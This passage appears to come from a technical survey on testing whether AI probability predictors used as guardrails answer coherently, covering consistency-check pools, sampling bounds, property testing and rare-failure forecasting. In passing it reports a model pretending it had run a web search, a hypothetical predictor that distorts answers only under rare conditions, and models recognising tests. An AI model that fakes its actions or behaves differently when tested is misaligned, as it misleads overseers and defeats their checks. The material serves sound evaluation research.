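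They then compared each forecaster's gaps with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger gaps tended to be less accurate. The correlations use the logarithmic measure of the gap and leave out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 every time. The last column gives the share of website sets that o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed.

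| Relation type | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Sets o1-mini failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
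| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional relation did best on the website questions, and the chained conditional did best on the news questions. On the news questions, the three highest correlations belong to "but", conditional and chained conditional. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything fails only these three relations, which may partly explain their higher correlations. A weak model can pass the other seven by staying close to 0.5, so passing them is weaker evidence that it forecasts well.

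These correlations are imprecise because they come from at most 14 forecasters, after leaving out at least one that did worse than guessing. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.92, and about −0.37 to 0.66 for one of 0.20. Many of the forecasters also shared a model, so they weren't independent. The results therefore support the conditional relation fairly well but can't show that "and-or" or "or" is useless.

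Part of the correlation also comes from stronger models doing better at everything. Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and got 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. These are not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten relation types together.

The correlation here measures how well a relation type ranks ordinary models by accuracy, so a low correlation isn't a reason to drop that type when testing for distorted answers. A predictor could be accurate almost everywhere and still give incoherent answers on a few negation pairs about harm.

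### Newer pools and newer models

Paleka and colleagues also made 3,000 sets from questions about events up to 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* later used these sets to test the model Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. Besides the changes in "and" and negation described earlier, the average violation after training fell by a third on the paraphrase checks and by two-thirds on the consequence checks.

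*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* builds each candidate set around one question from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data such as share prices. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a chain of events in which each implies the next and, where possible, a *partition* (a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen). The test set has 1,587 original questions. This method needs no relevance filter, because everything in a set concerns the same event, but it never links questions about different subjects and includes no conditional questions.

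The forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, was still far from coherent. The root-mean-square gap was 0.22 for negation pairs and 0.47 for partitions. Some of this was noise, since averaging ten runs cut the squared violations on negations and partitions by 42%.

Andrews and Sarkar avoided ordinary events. They divided a share's daily return into four ranges and asked about combinations of those ranges, so every relation between the questions follows from arithmetic and cannot be wrong. They measured incoherence as the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, where the size of a change is the largest adjustment to any single answer. This averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model they tested, and 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent.

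They also tested whether incoherence depends on how the questions fit together. Each set had eight questions, four about one share's return and four about joint events. In some sets the joint events added up to one of the single events, and in others they were spread out so that they never did. The sets that added up showed more incoherence, by 0.001 when they linked two shares and by 0.002 when they linked two days. It is therefore worth including all the parts of a sum in a pool, because the equation can't be checked if one is missing.

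The kind of question makes an even larger difference. Potash tested seven models from 2026 on several kinds of item. On simple items that stated every probability and left only arithmetic, no model had an average gap above 0.055 on the log-odds scale. On items that split a claim into parts and described the reliability of the evidence in words such as "almost always", the average gap ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A pool of only the simple items would have made all seven models look almost perfectly coherent.

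### When the relation is false

A pool can contain sets whose supposed relation doesn't hold. Suppose a language model writes "the home team loses" as the negation of "the home team wins" in a sport that allows draws. A coherent predictor might give 0.5 for a win, 0.25 for a draw and 0.25 for a loss. The probabilities for the supposed negation pair then add up to 0.75 instead of 1, so the tester records a gap of 0.25 even though nothing is wrong with the answers.

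A small share of such errors can swamp the real failures. Take a pool of 10,000 sets in which 5% have a false relation, and a predictor that fails 1% of the sound ones:

- The 9,500 sound sets produce 95 real failures.
- The 500 false ones produce up to 500 alarms.
- If all of them do, 500 of the 595 alarms are false, or 84%.

Not every false relation causes an alarm, since the answers may happen to fit it. But false alarms outnumber real ones as soon as more than 19% of the false relations cause one. In general, if a share m of the pool is mislabelled, a share f of those sets raise alarms, and the predictor fails a share r of the sound sets, the share of alarms that are false is

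m f / ( m f + (1 − m) r ).

The same 5% does little harm when a model is very incoherent. If the model fails 40% of sound sets, as o1-mini typically does in the table above, at most 12% of alarms are false. So a pool that was good enough for the models of 2024 may not be good enough for a predictor trained to be coherent.

A language model checked every set in the ForecastBench pool for false relations before use. It rejected 1 of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains and 35 of 404 partitions. Partitions are probably harder to write because the list has to cover every outcome without overlaps. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each type and found no errors. For each type, this shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 5.8%, because (1 − 0.058)^50 is about 0.05. An audit of this size therefore can't rule out the 5% error rate in the example.

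To be sure that at most a tenth of the alarms are false when the predictor fails 1% of sound sets, the tester needs an error rate below about 1 in 900. Confirming that by random audit would take about 2,700 hand-checked sets without a single error. Reading only the sets that raise an alarm takes much less work, since there are 595 of them in the example. The reviewer should judge each relation without seeing the predictor's answers, so that they don't influence the verdict.

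A second model can also help check the sets. Potash had Gemini 3.8 Flash split 1,500 factual claims into independent parts and then audit its own splits, of which it accepted 908. Claude rechecked those and rejected 59 (6.5%). Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, but the result suggests that a second model can catch errors that a model misses when checking its own sets. The whole process cost about $51.

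Expected evidence, "and", "or" and the conditional relation are safer than consequence and paraphrase because they hold for any two statements, as long as the combined questions are worded correctly. A tester could remove most wording errors with a fixed template that quotes both original questions and states how to combine them. Paleka and colleagues decided against this, partly because an unnatural format might make models behave differently. A template can't make consequence and paraphrase safe, because they depend on what the statements mean.

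### What the filters leave out

The opposite problem is that sound sets can be left out of the pool. The 242 website questions form 29,161 pairs, and only 2,000 of these, about 7%, become candidates. The relevance filter then discards nine in ten candidates, leaving 200, or 0.7% of all pairs. For a list of 1,000 questions, 200 would be 0.04% of the pairs.

Filtering out odd combinations makes sense for ordinary forecasters, because few people will ask about SpaceX and Sri Lankan rice together, and a model's answer may not matter much. But the rules of probability apply to odd combinations too, and the filter removes them predictably. Anyone who has the scoring instructions can run them and find out roughly which combinations no tester will ask about. A tester can easily fix this by reserving some places for rejected combinations. If 20 of the 200 places go to random picks from the 1,800 rejected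 combinations, each rejected combination has a 1 in 90 chance of entering the pool.

Other filters leave gaps too. Potash kept only items whose true probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because a predictor can look coherent too easily near 0 or 1. But most of a guardrail's questions are about harms that should be unlikely. If a predictor gives a probability of 0.01 where its other answers imply 0.08, the difference may determine whether the system releases a response. This filter would exclude all such cases from the pool.

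The choice of base questions matters most. Forecasting websites and news articles supply plenty of questions about elections and company results, but hardly any about whether a particular set of instructions would help someone make a toxin. A tester who cares about such questions has to get them elsewhere.

### Finding links between existing questions

A tester can look for links between questions people have already asked instead of writing linked sets. Prediction markets are an obvious source because people bet there on thousands of precisely worded statements. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for links between questions that settled on Polymarket, a large prediction market, from April 2024 to April 2025. They wanted to find arbitrage, meaning Dutch books against the market's prices.

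Markets were compared only if they had the same topic and end date. A language model, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, received the possible outcomes of two markets and listed the combinations that could occur. If any combinations were missing from the list, the markets were dependent. For example, "the Democrat wins" can't occur together with "the Republican wins by three points".

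The 305 markets about the US election of November 2024 gave 46,360 pairs:

| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 46,360 |
| Language model called them dependent | 1,576 |
| An automatic check found matching groups of outcomes | 374 |
| The researchers confirmed them by hand | 13 |

Of the 374 links that passed the automatic check, 361 were wrong. Many of them joined events that influence each other although neither determines the other, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the election. In others, the model confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or the Senate with the House. Eight ambiguous markets accounted for 1,469 of the bad pairs.

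This error rate is far higher than in the pools where a model writes the sets. The model was small by today's standards, and current ones would probably do better. But real links are very rare among existing questions, at about 1 in 3,600 pairs here, so even an accurate model will produce many false links for each real one. When a model instead writes a negation to create a link, the link is real unless the model makes a mistake.

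Saguillo and colleagues also used a strict definition, under which a group of outcomes in one market must happen if and only if a group in the other does. A tester could also use one-way implications, so some of the rejected pairs may still be useful. The date filter kept other useful pairs from being compared. For example, a team that wins the final must have won its semi-final, but the two matches end on different days. The model also gave unusable output for about a tenth of the election pairs.

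The confirmed links revealed inconsistent prices, and traders made about $95,000 from four of the pairs. Such links appeal to testers mainly because the questions come from real users and nobody wrote them as a test.

### Links from the predictor's own explanations

The Scientist AI design would produce linked sets in normal operation. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the predictor can answer a query y directly or use an *Explainer*, a trained component that proposes relevant statements. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how likely y is if the statement holds, then averages. For a question about whether a procedure yields a toxin, the Explainer might propose "the second step destroys the product".

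Call the proposed statement z. The tester adds its negation and checks that

Q(y|x) = Q(z|x) × Q(y|x, z) + Q(not z|x) × Q(y|x, not z).

This is the expected-evidence relation, so it holds for any z, even if the Explainer proposes an irrelevant statement. The statements also address the central issue in the query, which random pairs rarely do.

However, the predictor should do especially well on these sets, because training is supposed to penalise inconsistencies among statements like these. Good results on them may not carry over to other links, just as correcting a model on one relation type didn't reliably help on others. The pool would also contain only what the Explainer tends to propose. A tester should therefore add statements from people or from an unrelated model.

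### Sets built around logged queries

A tester can also start from the queries that a deployed predictor has received. Paleka and colleagues sketch a method that needs only one starting question, so it suits a log of such queries. GPT-4o writes related questions about causes, consequences and alternatives, and a program removes near-duplicates. GPT-4o then combines the remaining questions into linked sets that each include the original question. After the usual verification, the tester averages the gaps to get one score for the original question.

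For a guardrail, the tester might start with a logged query about whether releasing a certain answer would lead to serious harm. The tester could then add its negation, a broader statement that it implies ("releasing the answer leads to some harm") and a step on the way to the harm ("the user obtains the ingredients"). One set of each of the ten relation types takes 21 queries, counting the logged query once, which would cost about 90 cents at the highest price in Potash's experiment.

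Logged queries also include contexts with features that no covering array lists. If the tester keeps that context word for word in every query of the set, the test includes those features without anyone naming them. The tester should put any added assumption, such as "the user obtains the ingredients", in the question and leave the conversation unchanged.

A log only covers what users have asked so far, so it won't include new kinds of requests or, if it is short, rare ones. The tester still needs invented sets for those cases.

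## Drawing sets at random

Drawing sets at random from a pool lets a tester put an upper limit on how often the predictor fails, which covering arrays and hand-picked lists can't do. The limit holds for a particular *sampling distribution*, the rule that determines each set's chance of being drawn.

### What a run of passes proves

Let p be the chance that a random draw produces a set the predictor fails. One draw passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 1% and N is 299, this probability is just under 5%. A tester who sees all 299 draws pass can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

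For other rates, we solve (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/N.

The table adds the cost at Potash's highest price, with three queries per set.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $39 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $3,950 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | $395,000 |

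The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Each draw has the same chance p of finding a failure whether the pool holds ten thousand sets or all 41 billion groups of four that can be formed from 1,000 statements, so 299 passes rule out a 1% failure rate in either case.

The limit does not show which sets fail. If three million sets drawn at random from those 41 billion all passed, up to about 41,000 could still fail, and all of those could concern the same toxin.

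The limit rises with a few failures but is still useful. It is about 4.7/N for one failure in N draws and 6.3/N for two. The count should leave out any set whose relation turns out to be false.

Passing the test is weaker evidence if the developer tries several versions of a predictor. Suppose a developer tests 14 versions, each of which fails 1% of sets. The chance that at least one version passes all 299 draws is 51%, and the developer might release that one. Requiring each version to pass 561 draws in a row would bring the chance back down to 5%.

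Random draws are best at ruling out harms that require many wrong answers, such as the ten thousand in the illustration by Bengio and colleagues. If a predictor answers a million queries in the relevant period, ten thousand wrong answers are 1% of the total, and 299 passes would rule out that rate. If it answers a billion, they are one in 100,000, and the tester needs about 300,000 passes. Both pass counts assume that a distorted answer always fails the set built around it.

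### Choosing the distribution

The simplest choice is to give every set in the pool the same chance of being drawn. The resulting limit describes the pool, which may differ greatly from the queries that users send. A tester can instead match the draws to deployment by picking logged queries at random and building a set around each. Another option is to *stratify*, or divide the sets into groups (strata) and draw a fixed number from each. Relation type, topic and depth of context (how long the conversation has run) are natural ways to divide them.

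To compare these choices, suppose 1% of deployment queries come from long conversations about chemistry. The predictor fails every set built around those queries and passes all others. The tester makes 1,000 draws. Stratifying by ten relation types, five topics and four depths gives 200 strata with five draws each. Long chemistry conversations fill ten of these strata, one for each relation type.

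| How the tester draws | Share of draws affected | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly, from a pool with one affected set in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Matched to deployment | 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| Stratified | 5% | 50 | 0 |

The uniform draw does badly here because the pool contains few of the relevant sets. A pool built from news and forecasting websites might well contain few of them too.

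Stratifying works well only if the strata happen to separate the failures from everything else. If the predictor fails for anonymous users writing in French, who make up 1% of every stratum, the stratified tester expects ten failures, the same as with draws matched to deployment. Stratifying still helps when the predictor fails on only some of the sets in one stratum. If it fails on one in a hundred of the long chemistry sets, the stratified tester has a 39% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 9.5% for draws matched to deployment.

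But stratified draws also give a weaker limit for deployment as a whole. Suppose short everyday conversations make up 60% of traffic but get only 5% of the draws. They are then twelve times as common in deployment as in the tests. In general, if no kind of set is more than K times as common in deployment as in the tests, N passes limit the deployment failure rate to about

K × 3/N.

With K = 12, 1,000 passes give an upper limit of 3.6% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% for matched draws. If deployment includes a kind of set that the tester never draws, there is no limit. The limit within each stratum is also weak, since five passes only rule out failure rates above 45%. The number of draws from each stratum should depend on how much harm its failures would do.

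### Matching draws to deployment

OpenAI has tried matched draws on a large scale to measure misbehaviour rather than incoherence. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) picked user messages uniformly at random from ChatGPT traffic. They kept each conversation up to that message and had a new model write the next reply. A language model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

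Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error, and most of their other large errors, to differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Coherence testers therefore have reason to run the predictor with exactly the same software as in deployment, including any Explainer.

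The age of the conversations also matters. Predictions based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own more recent data. Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the latest traffic would have reduced the errors further.

Queries from real users are also harder to recognise as tests. A language model asked to spot tests flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Linked sets have less of this advantage because only one query in each set comes from a user. The tester writes the others, and a predictor might notice that they are unusual.

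### The linearity test

The 3/N limit applies to how often sets fail, but a tester would rather know how far the predictor's answers are from some coherent set of answers. *Property testing*, a field of computer science, studies when a few random checks can establish something like this. Its algorithms look at a tiny part of a huge object to distinguish objects that have a property from those that are far from having it.

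The classic example, and perhaps the oldest, comes from Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who published it in 1993. Take a function f that turns a string of n bits into a single bit. It is *linear* if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all strings x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function adds up some fixed selection of the bits. The test is:

1. Choose two strings x and y uniformly at random.
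2. Ask for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and otherwise reject.

A linear function always passes the test. Conversely, if the test rejects f with probability ε, some linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all strings. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short proof.

The proof, which is due to Mihir Bellare and others, goes as follows:

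1. Write each output as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The test then accepts when f(x) × f(y) × f(x + y) = 1, so the acceptance rate is ½ + ½ × the average of that product.
2. For each linear function, let c be the share of strings on which it agrees with f minus the share on which it disagrees. If it disagrees on a share d, then c = 1 − 2d.
3. Fourier analysis shows that the average product equals the sum of c³ over all linear functions, and that the sum of c² is 1. The average product is therefore no larger than the largest c.
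4. If the test rejects with probability ε, the average product is 1 − 2ε. So some linear function has c of at least 1 − 2ε, which means that it disagrees with f on at most a share ε of the strings.

The result doesn't depend on the input length n. With 1,000 bits, f has about 10^301 possible inputs, and there are equally many linear functions. Yet if 299 random triples (897 queries) produce no rejection, we can conclude with 95% confidence that f agrees with one of those linear functions on at least 99% of its inputs.

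Without links between the queries, a tester needs to see f at at least about n random strings, because the answers at fewer than n linearly independent strings always fit some linear function. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, give the exact order of growth as n + 1/ε, compared with 1/ε for linked queries. Random linked queries also let a tester recover correct answers when some of f's values are wrong.

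*Direct Sum Testing* (2019) gives a four-query test for another property, whether a two-valued function is a sum of parts that each depend on a single coordinate. The test's failure rate also bounds the function's distance from the nearest such sum, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

### Is there such a test for coherence?

De Finetti's bets offer one setting where a tester could draw sets of linked queries at random, at least in theory. Each bet pays a set amount in each possible world, and a coherent forecaster's fair price for a bet is its average payoff. The price is therefore a linear function of the payoffs, so the price of two bets together must equal the sum of their separate prices. A tester could draw two bets at random, ask for the price of each and of both together, and check whether the prices add up.

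The inputs here are lists of real numbers, and no uniform distribution over them exists. Arora and colleagues still give a test for the rule f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) that needs only about 1/ε queries. The test can measure distance over any distribution the tester can sample from, such as deployment traffic, but it must also query inputs that this distribution may never produce.

Exact equality would be too strict for a noisy predictor. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) gives a version that tolerates small errors in the answers. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) does the same for linear functions that depend on only k of their inputs, with a number of queries that grows slightly faster than k.

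A tester cannot ask a language-based predictor for these prices. With ten statements, a random bet is a list of up to 1,024 payoffs, one for each world, but a predictor of the Scientist AI kind answers only whether a statement is true. A linear price function can also give a negative price to a bet that never loses, so the tester would need further checks to confirm that the prices come from probabilities.

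For yes-or-no statements, the natural rule is that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B can't both be true. Suppose a function gives a number to every event that can be built from a list of statements, gives 0 to the impossible event, and misses this rule by at most Δ for every such pair. In the 1980s, Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved that the function is then within KΔ of one that obeys the rule exactly, where K is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of events. Ho and Kania (2026), in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant*, show that the smallest K that works is at most 18.71, and it is known to be at least 3.

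The exact function may give some events slightly negative values. If the predictor's answers are never negative and it gives probability 1 to an event that is certain, we can repair this by removing the negative part and rescaling. The answers are then at most four times as far from a true probability distribution as they were from the exact function. If the gap on every pair is at most 0.001, all the answers are within about 0.075 of a coherent set.

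This is consistent with the example of the three councillors, where every small check passed although the answers were incoherent, because the theorem needs an answer for every event and the tester there asked only about pairs of votes. Suppose the tester adds four questions: whether A is the odd one out, whether B is, whether C is, and whether the three votes are not all the same. Six checks of the sum rule now connect these to the old answers. For example, the probability that A and B vote differently must equal the probability that A is the odd one out plus the probability that B is. With the old answers at 0.9, at least one of the six checks must have a gap of 0.23 or more.

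The theorem doesn't give us a random test because it requires a small gap on *every* pair. Five statements have about 4.3 billion events, so a tester can't check them all. The linearity theorem, by contrast, needs only most triples to pass. Its proof depends on x, y and x + y each being uniformly random on its own, so a function can't behave well on sums and badly elsewhere. With events that exclude each other, "A or B" always covers more worlds than A does, so A, B and "A or B" can't all be uniformly random.

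A hypothetical predictor answers 1/3 for any event that covers fewer than half of the 1,024 worlds, 2/3 for any that covers more than half, and 1/2 for any that covers exactly half, except that it gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1. A tester builds random pairs by putting each world into A, B or neither with equal probability. A and B then each cover about a third of the worlds, and "A or B" covers about two-thirds. The predictor answers 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so it passes practically every check that the probabilities of A and B add up to that of "A or B". It also passes every negation check. But it would give ten mutually exclusive events, each covering about a tenth of the worlds, a total probability of more than 3. A tester who also drew smaller events would catch this immediately.

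So the choice of distribution matters even more here than for the 3/N limit. Compound events are also impractical to ask about, since a random one built from ten statements is a list of about 512 worlds. Real questions are short, and a predictor can easily distinguish "A and B" from A.

Other tests use conditional queries, in which the tester names a group of outcomes and gets a random draw from the distribution restricted to that group. The number of draws needed to check whether a distribution is uniform then doesn't grow with the number of outcomes, whereas with ordinary draws it grows as the square root of that number. Asking a predictor for P(B given A) looks similar, but these tests assume that a distribution exists, which is what a coherence tester wants to find out.

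All these results also assume that the answers don't change in response to the test. Arora and colleagues study an adversary who can alter t of a function's values after each query. Against the three-query linearity test, the adversary can spoil each sum before the tester asks for it, unless the tester makes at least about t queries. Better tests need only about log t + 1/ε queries, but no test works once t is around ε² × 2^n. A tester can avoid much of this problem by running each query in a separate session, so that the predictor has no record of the earlier ones.

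For now, a tester who draws ordinary linked sets can put an upper bound on how often such sets fail, but can't use that bound to tell how far the predictor is from the nearest coherent one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to draw

Some failures are too rare for direct sampling. As Williams and colleagues point out, a million simulated conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of catching it is about 9.5%. One response is to look at how close the tested inputs came to failing and extrapolate.

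Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each question, they measured the probability p that a model would give a specified harmful answer, even if it almost always refused. They converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest score in a much larger deployment.

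The straight-line method was tested on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, put to two Claude models and their base models. Samples of 100 to 1,000 questions were used to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. When 900 questions were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

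A coherence tester could try the same with gaps, since a gap is also a continuous measure of how close a set came to failing. Suppose that one set in 10 has a gap above 0.002, one in 100 above 0.004 and one in 1,000 above 0.006. If the pattern continues, one in 100,000 will exceed 0.010, the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use, even though no set in the test did. The forecasting studies measured harmful or unwanted outputs, so it is unclear how well the method works for gaps.

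The forecast rests on two assumptions that could easily fail. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment questions from the same distribution, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what goes wrong when the test contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of input. The forecast then reflects only the common inputs and can be far too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

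They also note that a better forecasting formula wouldn't necessarily help, because a model's scores on common inputs may carry little information about its scores on rare ones. An extreme case would be a distorter that answers honestly except under an unusual combination of conditions. Its gaps on common inputs could be tiny and follow a perfectly straight line.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk. That would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the gap as evidence of honesty.

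Other methods make the rare event more common and then correct for it. In *importance sampling*, a tester who draws some kind of input or output a hundred times as often as it naturally occurs counts each failure of that kind as a hundredth of a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, then reweighted the replies. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights.

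Their results also show that rewriting a question without changing its meaning could shift the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testing a single wording can be misleading. For the model Phi-4, one rewrite raised the chance from about one in a million to 19%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. It repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in the rare event. This method also relies on signals from inside the model.

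Both methods estimate how often a model produces a rare reply. When a predictor returns a single number for each query, the tester instead needs to find rare inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts and keeps, for example, the most severe tenth. It then generates variations of those prompts, discards any that fall below the same severity cutoff, and repeats the process with the new batch. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the worst thousandth of the original distribution. If 30% of them show the behaviour, its overall probability is about 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

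Eshra and colleagues applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 queries. The method could in principle work for linked sets if severity is measured as a gap and each variation keeps the relation intact.

An estimate of this kind can be too high or too low, and for safety an underestimate is usually worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise the two errors differently and still works when an estimate is exactly zero. The estimates also depend on the distribution the prompts are drawn from. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from random numbers, found that the results varied substantially with how they did this, and caution that the probabilities don't show how common a behaviour is in deployment. A tester who wants a deployment failure rate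 would have to start from logged queries and make sure that the variations keep the same mix of queries.

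## Searching for sets the predictor fails

A tester who wants examples of failures, not only an upper bound on their rate, can use earlier results to choose later tests. The simplest way is to keep the sets with the largest gaps, alter them slightly, test the altered versions and repeat. This search can find failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss.

### Random draws and search on a chess engine

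Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared the two approaches on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't check most of these scores, but the rules of chess link some of them:

- Board symmetry: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.
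- Recommended move: playing the move that Leela thinks best should leave its assessment about the same.
- Forced move: so should playing the only legal move.
- Mirroring: the score should stay the same if White and Black swap setups and the turn passes to the other side.

The table gives the percentage of positions in which two linked scores differed by more than the stated amount.

| Relation | Positions tested | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
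|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |

Large differences were rare. For board symmetry, they occurred in about 180 positions, or 0.09%. But some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

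Fluri and colleagues then searched for symmetry failures with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new boards from the most promising old ones:

1. Start with 1,000 random boards.
2. Rotate each board by 180 degrees and record how much Leela's score changes. This change is the board's *fitness*.
3. Choose parents in a way that favours boards with high fitness.
4. Swap pieces between pairs of parents, then make a small random change to each board, such as moving one piece to an empty square.
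5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random boards.

They ran the search three times and compared it with random sampling. Each method tested 50,000 boards. Leela examined 1,600 possible continuations per position instead of the usual 400.

| Method | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random boards | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Search, first run | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
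| Search, second run | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Search, third run | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The first run found nine times as many differences above 0.75 as random sampling did, and the second about twenty times as many. Random sampling found more of the small differences, so search suits a tester who is mainly worried about large ones. The search needed only Leela's scores, not its weights. All the chess experiments took 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

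When the engine searched eight times as many continuations per position, failures of the recommended-move relation fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. If that trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would require searching between 160 and 6,100 times as many continuations.

### Evolutionary search in ordinary language

A program can swap pieces between two chess positions more easily than it can swap parts of two sentences. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with descriptions of texts, such as "bar, Italian, rated 4, polite, no spelling mistakes". A language model turns each description into a request, the system under test replies, and a second language model scores the reply. The algorithm then makes new descriptions by swapping and changing features of those that led to the worst replies. On average, it found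 2.5 times as many failures as the comparison methods.

Their follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), ran over a million tests on chatbot safety, in-car navigation and car controls. It also measured how varied the failures were, by grouping similar ones and counting how many groups each method reached. These are the results for the safety tests on GPT-4o, with two hours of testing per run:

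| Method | Failures found | Groups reached |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evolutionary search | 216 | 58% |
| Search that rewards variety, with random replacements | 96 | 74% |
| Search that rewards variety, with distant replacements | 114 | 69% |
| t-way coverage | 79 | 73% |
| Random | 77 | 76% |

Plain search found nearly three times as many failures as random testing but fewer kinds, because it kept building new tests from the early ones that had exposed failures. The two other searches keep an archive of past failures and reward tests that differ from everything in it. Both also replace some of the tests that don't fail, one with random new tests and the other with new tests chosen to be far from the archive. On average across the systems, plain search reached 72% of the groups, while random testing and search with distant replacements each reached 78%.

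Sorokin and colleagues found that search had a significant advantage with only one of three language models on BMW's own car-control assistant. They also found that t-way coverage did about as well as random testing on most of the safety tests. On an open-source car assistant, t-way coverage found more failures than random testing but fewer kinds of failure.

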